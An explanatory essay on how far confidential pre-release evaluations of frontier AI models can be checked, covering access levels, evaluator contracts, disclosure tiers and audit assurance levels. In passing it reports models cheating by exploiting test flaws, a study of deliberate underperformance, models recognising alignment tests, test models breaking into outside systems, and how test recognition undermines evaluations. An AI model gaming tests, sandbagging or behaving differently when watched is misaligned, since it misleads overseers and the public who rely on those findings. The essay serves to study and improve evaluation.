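# Reproducibility of frontier AI findings made under confidentiality agreements

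## What a confidential evaluation is and what reproducing one would mean

A confidential evaluation is a test whose author has promised the model's developer to keep part of what went into it secret. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable systems of their day. Before releasing a model, these companies often let outsiders test whether it could help somebody make a pathogen or break into a computer network, or whether it could work around its own operators. The outsiders first sign a non-disclosure agreement. Their findings usually reach the public as a short summary in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards, and sometimes also as a longer report of their own.

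Developers and governments rely on these findings to judge whether a model is safe enough to release. In most sciences, a reader who doubts such an important result can repeat the experiment, but a reader of a system card usually can't, partly because of how models are made.

### From checkpoint to released model

Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called its weights, over weeks or months. The developer saves the weights at intervals, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. Early training teaches the model to predict text. Later stages teach it to follow instructions, to reason through problems in writing before it answers (its "chain of thought"), and to refuse harmful requests. Many developers also make a helpful-only version, which answers any request, however harmful, so that testers can see what the model could do if its refusals failed.

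The developer then builds safeguards around the chosen checkpoint, such as filters that screen prompts and answers. The public uses the model and its safeguards together through an API, an interface that lets outsiders send prompts while the model stays on the company's servers. A dated version served under a fixed name is called a snapshot.

Testers who start a few weeks before launch are therefore working with a model that is still changing. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the British government's AI Security Institute suggests doing most of the work on a "proxy" model that is ready sooner and resembles the one due for release. The institute acknowledges that it is an open scientific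 question how close the resemblance must be.

### Who does the testing

Few organizations conduct these evaluations. METR, a nonprofit, measures what AI agents can do on a computer without help. It takes no money from AI companies but uses a good deal of free model access from them. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. SecureBio covers biology and wrote a widely used virology test. Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave, and Irregular, a security firm, tests models' hacking ability.

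Evaluators receive different access depending on the question. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that those testing GPT-5 on biology and hacking got the model both with and without its safety mitigations, while several other testers could read its chain of thought. METR had wider access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, and non-public information about how they use and monitor AI internally.

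Government bodies can ask for more access. The UK AI Security Institute wants a helpful-only version of the model, the ability to turn off safeguards and train the model further, and regular talks with the developer's own evaluation staff. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models that were still unreleased. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers frequently give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, and that its agreements allow testing in classified settings.

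Access of this kind depends on goodwill and politics. The US government at one point asked American developers not to share unreleased models with the British institute, but had dropped the request by October 2026, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It has no permanent leader and about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it has stopped publishing its research.

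Private auditors may soon join the list. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised the White House that they will hire one by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

### How a pre-release evaluation runs

An evaluator signs the agreement before getting access to the model, and a careful one uses the time before access begins to prepare. The AI Security Institute writes and reviews its methods, scoring rules and a draft of the report before it connects to the model, because there will be no time later. Its automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results are surprising, specialists spend another week or two drawing out the model's abilities by hand, and a serious finding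 can lead to several weeks of work by outside experts.

Few people inside the evaluating organization know the details of a confidential evaluation. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each non-public model an animal code name, which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only the researchers on that evaluation can generate or see the model's outputs. This is sensible security, but it also means that most of the colleagues who might have caught a mistake never see the data.

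The assessors then write up their findings, and the developer reads the write-up before anyone else does. OpenAI, for example, reviews and approves its assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and includes a summary in the system card.

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, shows the sequence from access to publication. METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a second version it calls "railfree", the raw chain of thought, a setup guide and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post before publication. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation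 as robust formal oversight.

### Degrees of access

Evaluators' access to a model can mean very different things. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort the kinds of access by depth in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

| Access | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|
| None before release | Test the commercial product, like any customer |
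| Black-box | Send prompts and read answers. May include earlier checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the raw chain of thought and the option of switching filters off |
| Grey-box | Also see the probability the model gives to each possible next word-fragment, view some internal signals, and fine-tune the model (train it further) on the evaluator's own data |
| White-box | Read and alter the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer), see its gradients (how its output would shift if its weights did), and inspect its filters directly |

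The chain of thought is in the black-box row, although reading it can change what a result means. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose if it believed that a high score might block its release. The model answered correctly, but OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs of recognising an alignment test in 52 per cent of those runs, compared with none of the comparison runs. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have reported the reassuring result without the signs that the model recognised the test.

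Deeper access also makes measurements more precise. An evaluator who can see the probabilities needs fewer repeated samples to estimate how often the model gives a certain answer. White-box methods have also exposed harmful behaviour that prompting missed in openly available models. As of January 2026, however, Charnock and colleagues had found no public record of an outside evaluator trying these methods on a closed frontier model.

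The same paper defines three access levels by the depth of access, how much the developer tells the evaluator, and how long the evaluator gets. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards. AL2 adds grey-box access and a detailed account of the developer's own test methods. AL3 adds white-box access and full internal reports. The paper ties these levels to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it but treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations. In practice, evaluators have had less time; the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week at most.

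### Four ways to check a result

Suppose an evaluator tests a non-public model, code-named Heron, on 200 hacking tasks with one attempt at each. Heron solves 60, or 30 per cent. The developer has said it will add safeguards to any model that reaches 40 per cent, so the system card reports that Heron is below that threshold. People who doubt such a finding can check it in four different ways.

**Re-analysis** means computing the result again from the original data, without running the model. An analyst obtains the 200 transcripts and finds that in six of the successes, Heron had come across a file containing the answers. Counting those six as failures lowers the score to 54 of 200, or 27 per cent.

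Scoring decisions can greatly change an evaluation's result. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting flaws in the test. The same set of runs gave a time horizon of about 11 hours when cheats were scored as failures, 71 hours when they were discarded, and more than 270 hours when they were accepted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

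**Reproduction** means running the same test on the same model and getting the same result within sampling error. For example, a second team gives the same checkpoint the same 200 tasks in the same harness, which is the software that provides the model's instructions and tools, sets its limits and scores its answers. The team counts 66 successes, or 33 per cent. A model's answers vary from run to run, and the gap between two runs of this size has a standard error of up to about 4.6 percentage points, so a gap of three points is within sampling error. The finding therefore reproduces, along with its flaw if the answer file is still there.

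**Replication** means testing the same claim with new data, a new harness or a related model. Suppose a third team cannot get the checkpoint, so it tests the version of Heron that the developer later released. It writes 150 new tasks of similar difficulty and gives the model better tools and more compute. Heron solves 63 of them, or 42 per cent. The original count could still be correct, and the new result has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so it does not prove that Heron crosses the threshold. But nobody should now base a release decision on the original 30 per cent, and somebody has to find out whether the tools, the tasks or the model made the difference.

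**Contestation** means asking whoever is responsible for a finding to correct, qualify or withdraw it, on stated grounds. For example, a critic might write to the evaluator and the developer that six successes were tainted, that the harness was weak, and that the test can't support a conclusion as strong as "below the line". The critic doesn't need access to the model, but does need enough published detail to locate the error and a recipient with a duty, or at least a willingness, to reply.

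Usage of these terms varies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' industry body, uses "replication testing" to cover running an evaluation again with identical prompts and scoring, which is reproduction in the sense above. According to the report, this is hard because it may require a near-identical model and a complete record of the original procedure, including the exact prompts and scoring rubrics, and assessors often have neither. When they have both, the exercise tends to be worthwhile because it reveals coding errors in the original test and results that depend on the wording of a prompt.

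### Why the secrecy, and what it costs

Some of the secrecy protects the public. A transcript from a biology test may contain a dangerous answer, and a record of how testers got past a safeguard would help others do the same. Some of it guards against theft. Outsiders who can see a model's word probabilities can work out details of its architecture, and Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients could help an attacker recover parts of the model. Secrecy also protects ordinary trade secrets, such as the make-up of the training data. An evaluator who works for several rival companies can unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. METR warns its staff that even confirming they *don't* have access to something gives information away.

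Evaluators also keep secrets from developers. If test questions enter training data, later scores measure memory rather than ability. The AI Security Institute therefore seeks guarantees that companies will not log its prompts, and it avoids revealing its full method to them. Publishing every task would let anyone check the current result, but it would also make the test unreliable for the next model.

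The harm to science is that errors go uncorrected. Charnock and colleagues argue that independent replication needs lasting access to the same model, which also stops a developer from showing only its most flattering runs. They think companies could give much more access at tolerable risk by using safeguards common in other industries, such as supervised reading rooms, expiring accounts and logs of every action. That seems right for grey-box access, which companies have already granted in part. For white-box access it is still mostly a hope, because nobody has yet tested those safeguards with a closed frontier model.

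### What stands in the way

The tested model is unavailable for a repeat evaluation because the tester's access ends and the public may get a different version or none at all. Even a tester who is still working may be unable to check the final product. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a launch whose final safeguards the British institute could not verify.

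The method is undisclosed, and a score means little without the harness and token budget used to produce it. In one set of British hacking tests that OpenAI cites, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still rising when the budget ran out. A reader who knows the score but not the budget can't tell whether a second result contradicts the first. The rules of testing can also be secret. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

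The tester also cannot publish freely. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI has made public, the outputs of a non-public model are confidential, and the tester needs written approval before publishing anything. This obstacle can remain even when the tester has access to the model and knows the method. METR had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and knew its own method in full, but it still needed OpenAI's permission to post.

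## Sorting a finding by the kind of check it allows

How far an outsider can check a finding depends on what kind of statement it is and how much the developer withholds. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends reading safety evaluations the way biologists read papers in a journal club, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. In Batalis's example, a paper reports that a treatment suppresses the production of a protein, on the evidence that treated cells contain less of it. The cells could also contain less because they break the protein down faster.

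Most findings about frontier models take one of four forms: the model produced something, it does something at a certain rate, it showed no sign of something, or the company follows a certain process. A sentence in a system card often combines several of these, and a reader has to separate them before deciding what would count as a check.

### Existence: "the model produced this"

If a model has produced a proof, a working exploit or a design, an outsider with a copy can often check it without using the model.

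Mathematics provides an unusually clean case. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model, Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that instead of a conventional paper, Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that expresses mathematical arguments precisely enough for a computer to check every step.

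Other people had verified the proof by the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four criteria: the formal statement has to be the real Riemann hypothesis, the code has to compile, the theorem it proves has to be that same statement, and the proof has to be valid. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported file, and several independently written checking programs accepted it. None of the criteria concerns Claude, so nobody needed to know which version Alpöge used, what he typed into it or how many attempts failed.

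Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check without permission. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) provides the exported proof, a log of every check, the commands for rerunning them, and a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The fastest checker needs about 50 gigabytes of memory and took under four minutes on 64 processor threads. The log also records that two older programs declined the proof, rather than rejecting it, because they could not handle one construction in it.

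Someone still has to check that the product matches the claim. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is trivially false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number. The same post examines the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. In around 38 cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never said that the code stated the main theorem, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed that it did.

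The checking programs can also have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's core checker and its alternatives in 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. In response, Breitner built a checker with a formal proof of its correctness, and the community used it to check the Riemann proof.

Anyone with enough memory could check the proof, but outsiders know only what Alpöge told them about its length and how much of the work Claude did alone. Alpöge first explained the missing paper by saying that it ran to more than 250,000 pages. He later called that figure a joke, and the true length is about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

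Safety findings can take this form too. For example, a defender with a copy of an exploit can test whether it gives control of the target machine. But such a product is often too dangerous to publish, and a copy alone does not prove that a particular model made it without help.

Sometimes outsiders get no output to check. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems. Holz points out in *Who checks what AI can do?* that people outside the three companies had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) contrasts these incidents with new mathematical results from an OpenAI system, which came with proofs that others could check. Taylor heads an AI company and favours public testing tools, but the contrast does not depend on whether such tools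 are the right remedy.

### Rate: "it does this in 12 per cent of runs"

An outsider can confirm from one transcript that a model can lie to a user, but needs the samples, the settings and the scoring to check a claim that it lies in 12 per cent of runs.

The samples have to include every run, even those the evaluator threw out, and come with an explanation of how the evaluator chose the prompts. Lying in 12 per cent of ordinary conversations would be far more alarming than lying in 12 per cent of conversations designed to provoke it. The total number of runs also matters, because 12 per cent of 25 runs is only three lies, which leaves very wide error bars. The settings include the checkpoint, the instructions, the tools and the token budget.

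Readers most easily overlook the scoring. Evaluators often have a second model judge the transcripts because people don't have time to read thousands of them. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which the judge disagrees with most human raters on about 8 per cent of a calibration sample. If a judge with that error rate reports a rate of 12 per cent, the true rate could be anywhere from 4 per cent, if all its errors were false alarms, to 20 per cent, if they were all missed cases. A reader can't work out the true rate from the published figure, but could from the transcripts.

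Such choices can affect results more than what evaluators set out to measure. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by Alexandra Chouldechova and others on attack success rates, the share of attempts that get a model to do something it should refuse. That work found that differences in reported rates often come from how each group measured rather than how good its attacks were.

ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance for an international network of government evaluators, calls for sharing enough information that others can understand, trust and responsibly use a result. Confidentiality may rule out releasing transcripts, but it is much harder to see why it should rule out reporting the number of runs, the token budget or the scoring rule.

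### Absence: "no sign of dangerous capability"

Release decisions often depend on an evaluator having looked for something and not found it. Even under ideal conditions, such a result doesn't prove that the thing is absent, but a short calculation can quantify the remaining uncertainty.

Suppose an evaluator runs *n* independent trials and never sees the behaviour. Let *p* be the chance of seeing it in any one trial. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is

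(1 − *p*)^*n*

The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the statistical rule of three, if an event never occurs in 300 trials, the upper bound on its rate is 3/300, or 1 per cent. A model that misbehaves once in a hundred runs would still have about a 5 per cent chance of producing 300 clean ones. If customers ran that model a million times a day, it would misbehave about 10,000 times. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would require 30,000 clean trials.

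The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble the use people are worried about. Running ten tasks thirty times each produces 300 results, but if success depends mostly on the task, the evaluator has closer to ten independent trials. The upper bound for ten clean trials is about 26 per cent.

Weak elicitation is a bigger problem, because *p* is then the chance of success with one particular harness and budget. Suppose a model can break into a certain network almost every time if it gets 50 million tokens. An evaluator who allows it only 10 million will see 300 failures in 300 trials and report an upper bound of 1 per cent. Running more trials would only give a more precise estimate of the success rate at 10 million tokens.

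A model that recognises tests and is capable of deception could also appear harmless during an evaluation and behave differently once people are using it, as Apollo Research (2026) warns. Suppose a model recognises half of 300 trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 150 provide any information, so the upper bound doubles to 2 per cent. Half is plausible, given how often GPT-5.5 showed signs of recognising Apollo's test. But this calculation is optimistic because it assumes the model recognises trials at random. If the model recognises exactly those trials that contain a real temptation, the evaluator has no useful trials left and can't set a bound.

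Outsiders can refute an absence claim much more easily than they can confirm one, because refuting it takes only one counterexample, which is an existence claim. Anyone who gets the released model to do something the evaluator said it couldn't do has disproved the claim, provided the released model is close enough to the tested one. The narrower claim that the evaluator never saw the model do it in 300 trials may still be true.

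### Process: "our safeguards cover all internal use"

A finding about how a company operates can't be tested by prompting its model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says an auditor would instead need release checklists, logs of problems that staff escalated, records of decisions and past incidents, and interviews with people in several departments. The interviews matter because staff know whether written policies are followed in practice. An auditor also needs to know who wrote each document and what incentives they had.

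A claim that all uses of a model are monitored is also an absence claim, because it implies that no unmonitored use exists. Suppose a company lists 40 internal uses of a model, four of them unmonitored, and an auditor examines ten at random. The auditor has a 30 per cent chance of missing all four, and that figure assumes the list is complete. To look for unlisted projects, Brundage and colleagues propose compute accounting, which means tracking what a company's processors were doing so that an undeclared training run would leave a gap in the record. They concede that this is technically hard, and that less intensive audits will have to take absence claims of this kind on trust.

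### Grading by disclosure

In a paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Vishwarupe and colleagues at Oxford argue that frontier AI safety suffers from an "evidential inversion". In most of machine learning, researchers are expected to disclose more as their claims become more consequential, but in safety, they say, the most consequential claims are often the least reproducible. Anyone can rerun a standard image-recognition test, because the code and data are public. A statement that outside testers found a model gave no meaningful help with biological weapons matters far more, but it usually consists of a few lines of prose without a protocol.

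In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, companies averaged 40 points out of 100, and the weighted average for flagship developers had fallen by nine points in a year. Six major developers scored zero for disclosing information about their models. No developer adequately reported how far its test questions overlapped with its training data.

These figures show that companies disclose little, but they don't quite show that companies disclose least where it matters most. Vishwarupe and colleagues ranked the claims by consequence and reproducibility using their own judgement. Their ranking is plausible, and Holz makes the same observation. But the Riemann proof was as consequential as any result in mathematics, and outsiders checked it in a day. The inverse relationship between consequence and reproducibility therefore comes partly from the form of the claims. The most consequential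 safety findings mostly concern absence or process, and they would stay hard to check even if companies published everything.

The proposed remedy starts with a claim inventory, in which authors would list each safety claim in a paper, the evidence needed to evaluate it and the uncertainties that remain. They would also state which checkpoint they tested, in what environment and with which safeguards running. Each claim would then go into one of three tiers.

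Tier 1, the default, requires authors to publish enough material for anyone to rerun the test, and it supports a claim at full strength. Tier 2 is for material that would be dangerous to publish. Independent experts examine it in confidence at a secure host and publish a short statement on whether it supports the claim. If it does, the claim counts as strong but qualified. Tier 3 covers evidence that even those experts can't see. Authors must "right-scale" the claim, reducing it to what the accessible evidence can support. They may report the unseen evidence as context, but may not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

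A worked example in the paper uses an imaginary model, Frontier-7B. Its developers report that new training raised refusals on a public test from 71 to 94 per cent, which is a Tier 1 claim. They also report that the model stays below a weapons-related threshold on 2,400 secret prompts, and this claim goes to a Tier 2 panel. The panel finds it adequately supported, with three caveats: the judge model makes errors, the model had no agent tools, and nobody tested whether the model recognised the evaluation. "Adequately" seems too generous, because most of the 2,400 prompts could be worthless if the model recognised the test, and leaving out the tools is weak elicitation.

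Authors could game the tiers by calling ordinary material dangerous. Vishwarupe and colleagues would let reviewers challenge the choice of tier and have the conference reject papers that claimed secrecy in bad faith. That might work at a conference, though the proposed pilot would handle at most five Tier 2 papers per cycle. But most pre-release findings appear in system cards, which no conference can reject. A company could also submit only a score for peer review and publish the reassuring conclusion on its own blog. The paper replies that companies want the prestige of peer review, and that a company unable to show its evidence even in confidence has revealed something about its claim. Readers can apply the second point to any system card, whether or not NeurIPS adopts the proposal.

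Strict grading could also suppress useful warnings. Under the proposed rules, Tier 3 evidence can't establish either that a model has crossed a danger threshold or that it hasn't. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding too much evidence before regulating leads to systematic neglect of certain risks. Calls for evidence-based policy have delayed action and protected industries before, with tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985.

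Reassurances and warnings should be held to different standards. Reassurances should be limited to what others can check, because people will rely on them even if they are false. A warning that outsiders can't check shouldn't settle the matter either, but it is reason enough to have someone with clearance investigate, even though some investigations will turn out to be unnecessary.

### Grading by depth of audit

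Disclosure tiers measure how much of the evidence other people can see, whereas the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose measure how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. The AALs are separate from Charnock and colleagues' access levels, AL1 to AL3.

| Level | What the auditor does | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Tests one system through an API, typically for a few weeks, and relies heavily on the company's statements | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
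| AAL-2, moderate | Spends months with grey-box access, reruns a sample of the company's tests, reads decision records and interviews staff | Problems outside the sample, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Monitors the company for years, with white-box access and authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
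| AAL-4, very high | Assumes the company may be cheating, verifies the hardware and inspects sites at short notice | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of yet | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the costs are rough guesses. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

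The sample conclusions show what each level adds. An AAL-1 auditor might make an absence claim with stated limits, such as having found no evidence, within three weeks and through an API, that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor might report having reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. The finding about staff is a process claim, which at AAL-1 would have rested mainly on the company's word.

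Companies can game this scale too. A company could buy an AAL-1 engagement and advertise itself as "audited", although Brundage and colleagues admit that some professions would not call such a light review an audit. It could also keep auditors away from awkward areas. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse inference whenever a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do.

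Readers should not discount a warning because it comes from an audit at a low assurance level. A working exploit that an AAL-1 auditor obtains in three weeks is just as real as one found in a three-year investigation. The limits of AAL-1 weaken a finding that the model is safe far more than a finding that it is dangerous.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anybody could cleanly verify or falsify, and that researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Cotra therefore considers much of the talk of "verifying" and "auditing" premature, a doubt that applies to both scales. A claim inventory would help with the first problem by making a company write down exactly what it is claiming, but neither scale solves the second. An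 AAL-3 auditor with full access to the weights would still have to use tests of unknown validity, and the high grade might make the result look sounder than it is.

Readers with no special access can still do something with each form of claim.

| Form of claim | Evidence needed | Strongest check open to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: "the model produced this" | The product, plus records of the run if it matters which model made it or how much help it had | Examine or run the product, if it is public |
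| Rate: "it does this in 12 per cent of runs" | All the samples, the settings and the scoring rule | Re-analyse the transcripts if they are public; otherwise run a similar test on the released model |
| Absence: "no sign of dangerous capability" | The number of independent trials, the elicitation effort and signs of whether the model recognised the test | Work out the upper bound from 3/*n*, and look for a counterexample in the released model |
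| Process: "our safeguards cover all internal use" | Internal records, compute accounts and interviews with staff | Compare the company's statements with known incidents and with any auditor's report, noting its assurance level |

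## Reading the agreement and allowing for what it withholds

An evaluator's contract with a developer limits what the public can learn from the test. Two teams could get the same result but publish very different reports because only one needed the developer's approval. So after working out what kind of claim a finding is, a reader also has to find the contract's terms and decide how much they weaken the finding.

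### Where the terms appear

Evaluators and developers seldom publish their contract, so readers have to piece together its terms from several sources. The best place to start is the evaluator's own report. METR opened its report on GPT-5.6 Sol with a "note on independence". The footnote to that note matters more than the note because METR disclosed there that OpenAI could legally have blocked some of METR's conclusions.

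A system card is a poorer guide because the developer edits it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that it has the final say over what goes into its system cards, although it shows evaluators any summary before publishing.

The same survey shows that a general statement of company policy isn't enough, because OpenAI's control over what evaluators publish varies by finding. The survey offered companies six publication arrangements, ranging from evaluators publishing without approval to findings staying inside the company, and OpenAI ticked four. Evaluators can publish freely if they test the released model on their own, but they need approval to publish pre-release results. In some cases OpenAI publishes agreed excerpts from an evaluator's report, and in others it writes its own summary. It did not tick the option of promising in advance to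 reproduce an independent report without redactions.

For any finding, a reader wants to know who had to approve the text, what the developer could remove, whether the evaluator could tell readers about the removals, and who would have settled a disagreement. It also helps to know whether anyone outside the agreement would have noticed if the evaluation had ended without a report.

### What OpenAI's contract excerpts allow

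In the appendix to its 2025 post on external testing, OpenAI printed three passages from its agreements with evaluators and called them illustrative. Two refer to the evaluator as the "Supplier" and the third mentions a "Researcher", so they may come from different contracts, and perhaps no evaluator signed all three.

Under the first passage, evaluators may use their work in research and academic publications if the use isn't commercial, they disclose no confidential information without advance written permission, and OpenAI approves the text in writing beforehand. The published wording doesn't limit the grounds on which OpenAI may refuse.

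Confidential information includes OpenAI's "Non-Public Models", their outputs, and anything the evaluator created or discovered by using them. A model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the evaluator's proposed publication date. The definition also covers "versions and snapshots", so a checkpoint can stay confidential long after OpenAI releases a model of the same name.

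Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model that solved 30 per cent of its hacking tasks, uses OpenAI's wording. In March 2026 an evaluator finds that an early checkpoint of Heron lies to users in 12 per cent of runs. The developer retrains the model and releases a different version in May. In June the evaluator wants to publish.

The name Heron is public by then, but the March checkpoint isn't and probably never will be. Its transcripts and the 12 per cent figure remain confidential, and so, arguably, does the conclusion that something went wrong in training. The evaluator can ask for written approval or repeat the test on the public version, because results from independent tests of a deployed model need no approval under the policy OpenAI described in the survey. But if the retraining worked, the new test might find lies in only 1 per cent of runs. That result would be accurate,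 but readers would learn nothing about the fault or how the developer came to fix it.

The evaluator is better off if the developer releases the exact version the evaluator tested. Because the definition depends on the publication date, that version stops being non-public on launch day, and the third passage exempts results from any version that OpenAI has made generally available. But the first passage still gives OpenAI the right to approve the text, and according to OpenAI's survey answer, the agreement covers results from the pre-release period. The exemption never applies to helpful-only versions, because they are never released to the public.

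The third passage also ends the duty of confidence two years after disclosure. For material that Heron's developer handed over in March 2026, that means March 2028, when few people would still be using Heron. Trade secrets, however, stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because competitors lack it and that its owner takes care to protect. Details of a training method would probably qualify. The bare fact that a checkpoint lied in 12 per cent of runs seems a much weaker candidate, but a company could argue that it reveals how well the method works. The published passages contain no procedure for settling that argument, so a small nonprofit would have to ask permission or publish and risk a lawsuit.

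The second passage makes the terms of the agreement confidential too. An evaluator bound by it can't explain its own restrictions without permission, which is partly why the public knows so little about these contracts.

OpenAI lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that came out after it reviewed them for confidentiality and accuracy. These reports show that evaluators can get approval to publish, but not how often OpenAI refuses it or how many evaluators decide not to ask.

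### An informal understanding about a legal right

METR's reports on OpenAI's models show how approval can work. After the GPT-5 report in 2025, METR's Lucas Sato listed the redactions in a comment on the forum LessWrong. METR had taken out details and wording of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had given OpenAI on 1 August. Sato wrote that the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone.

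A short list like that is more useful than a bare assurance. An outsider can learn from it, for instance, that the report contains less of the model's reasoning than METR saw, so outsiders have less material for judging whether METR interpreted the reasoning correctly. The list would have been more useful in the report itself, where more readers would have found it.

METR published its GPT-5.6 Sol report in 2026 on similar terms, with an informal understanding about what OpenAI would check. METR considers such reviews very reasonable because they let developers share technical details without worrying that those details will spread. METR is also free to publish any part of the evaluation that depends only on information that has since become public.

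METR's statement that it changed no conclusions is good evidence about that report, but much weaker evidence about what would happen to a damaging one. METR had concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, so OpenAI had little reason to use its legal right. If a company and an evaluator disagreed about a serious finding, the contract would matter more than their informal understanding. There is also a selection effect, because a note that the developer changed nothing can appear only in a report that the developer allowed to be published.

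### Approving facts instead of conclusions

METR agreed to different terms for its Frontier Risk Report. The assessment covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR wrote a private report for each company, each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response, to correct details or add information.

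A company could therefore withhold facts but not veto conclusions. Until it had approved some non-public information for the report, it could also withdraw for any reason without METR telling the public, which METR calls silent exit. The four named companies all stayed, but the public can't know whether another joined and then left, so readers can't infer anything about a developer from its absence from the report.

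The report begins with a redaction statement, in which an evaluator tells readers what it removed and whether the removals mattered. METR wrote that, apart from anything the report notes explicitly, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions".

That sentence is narrower than it looks. A reader first has to search the report for the explicit notes. METR decided what was "important", a judgement it acknowledges was subjective, and noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Companies had several interesting details removed that supported key claims, and METR did not think these worth a note. Because the statement covers only METR's conclusions, a reader with a different question, such as which of the four companies monitors its models best, might have found the missing material very important.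 A good redaction statement would describe what kind of material is missing, as Sato's list for GPT-5 did, and how much the evaluator thinks it matters, as the Frontier Risk Report's did.

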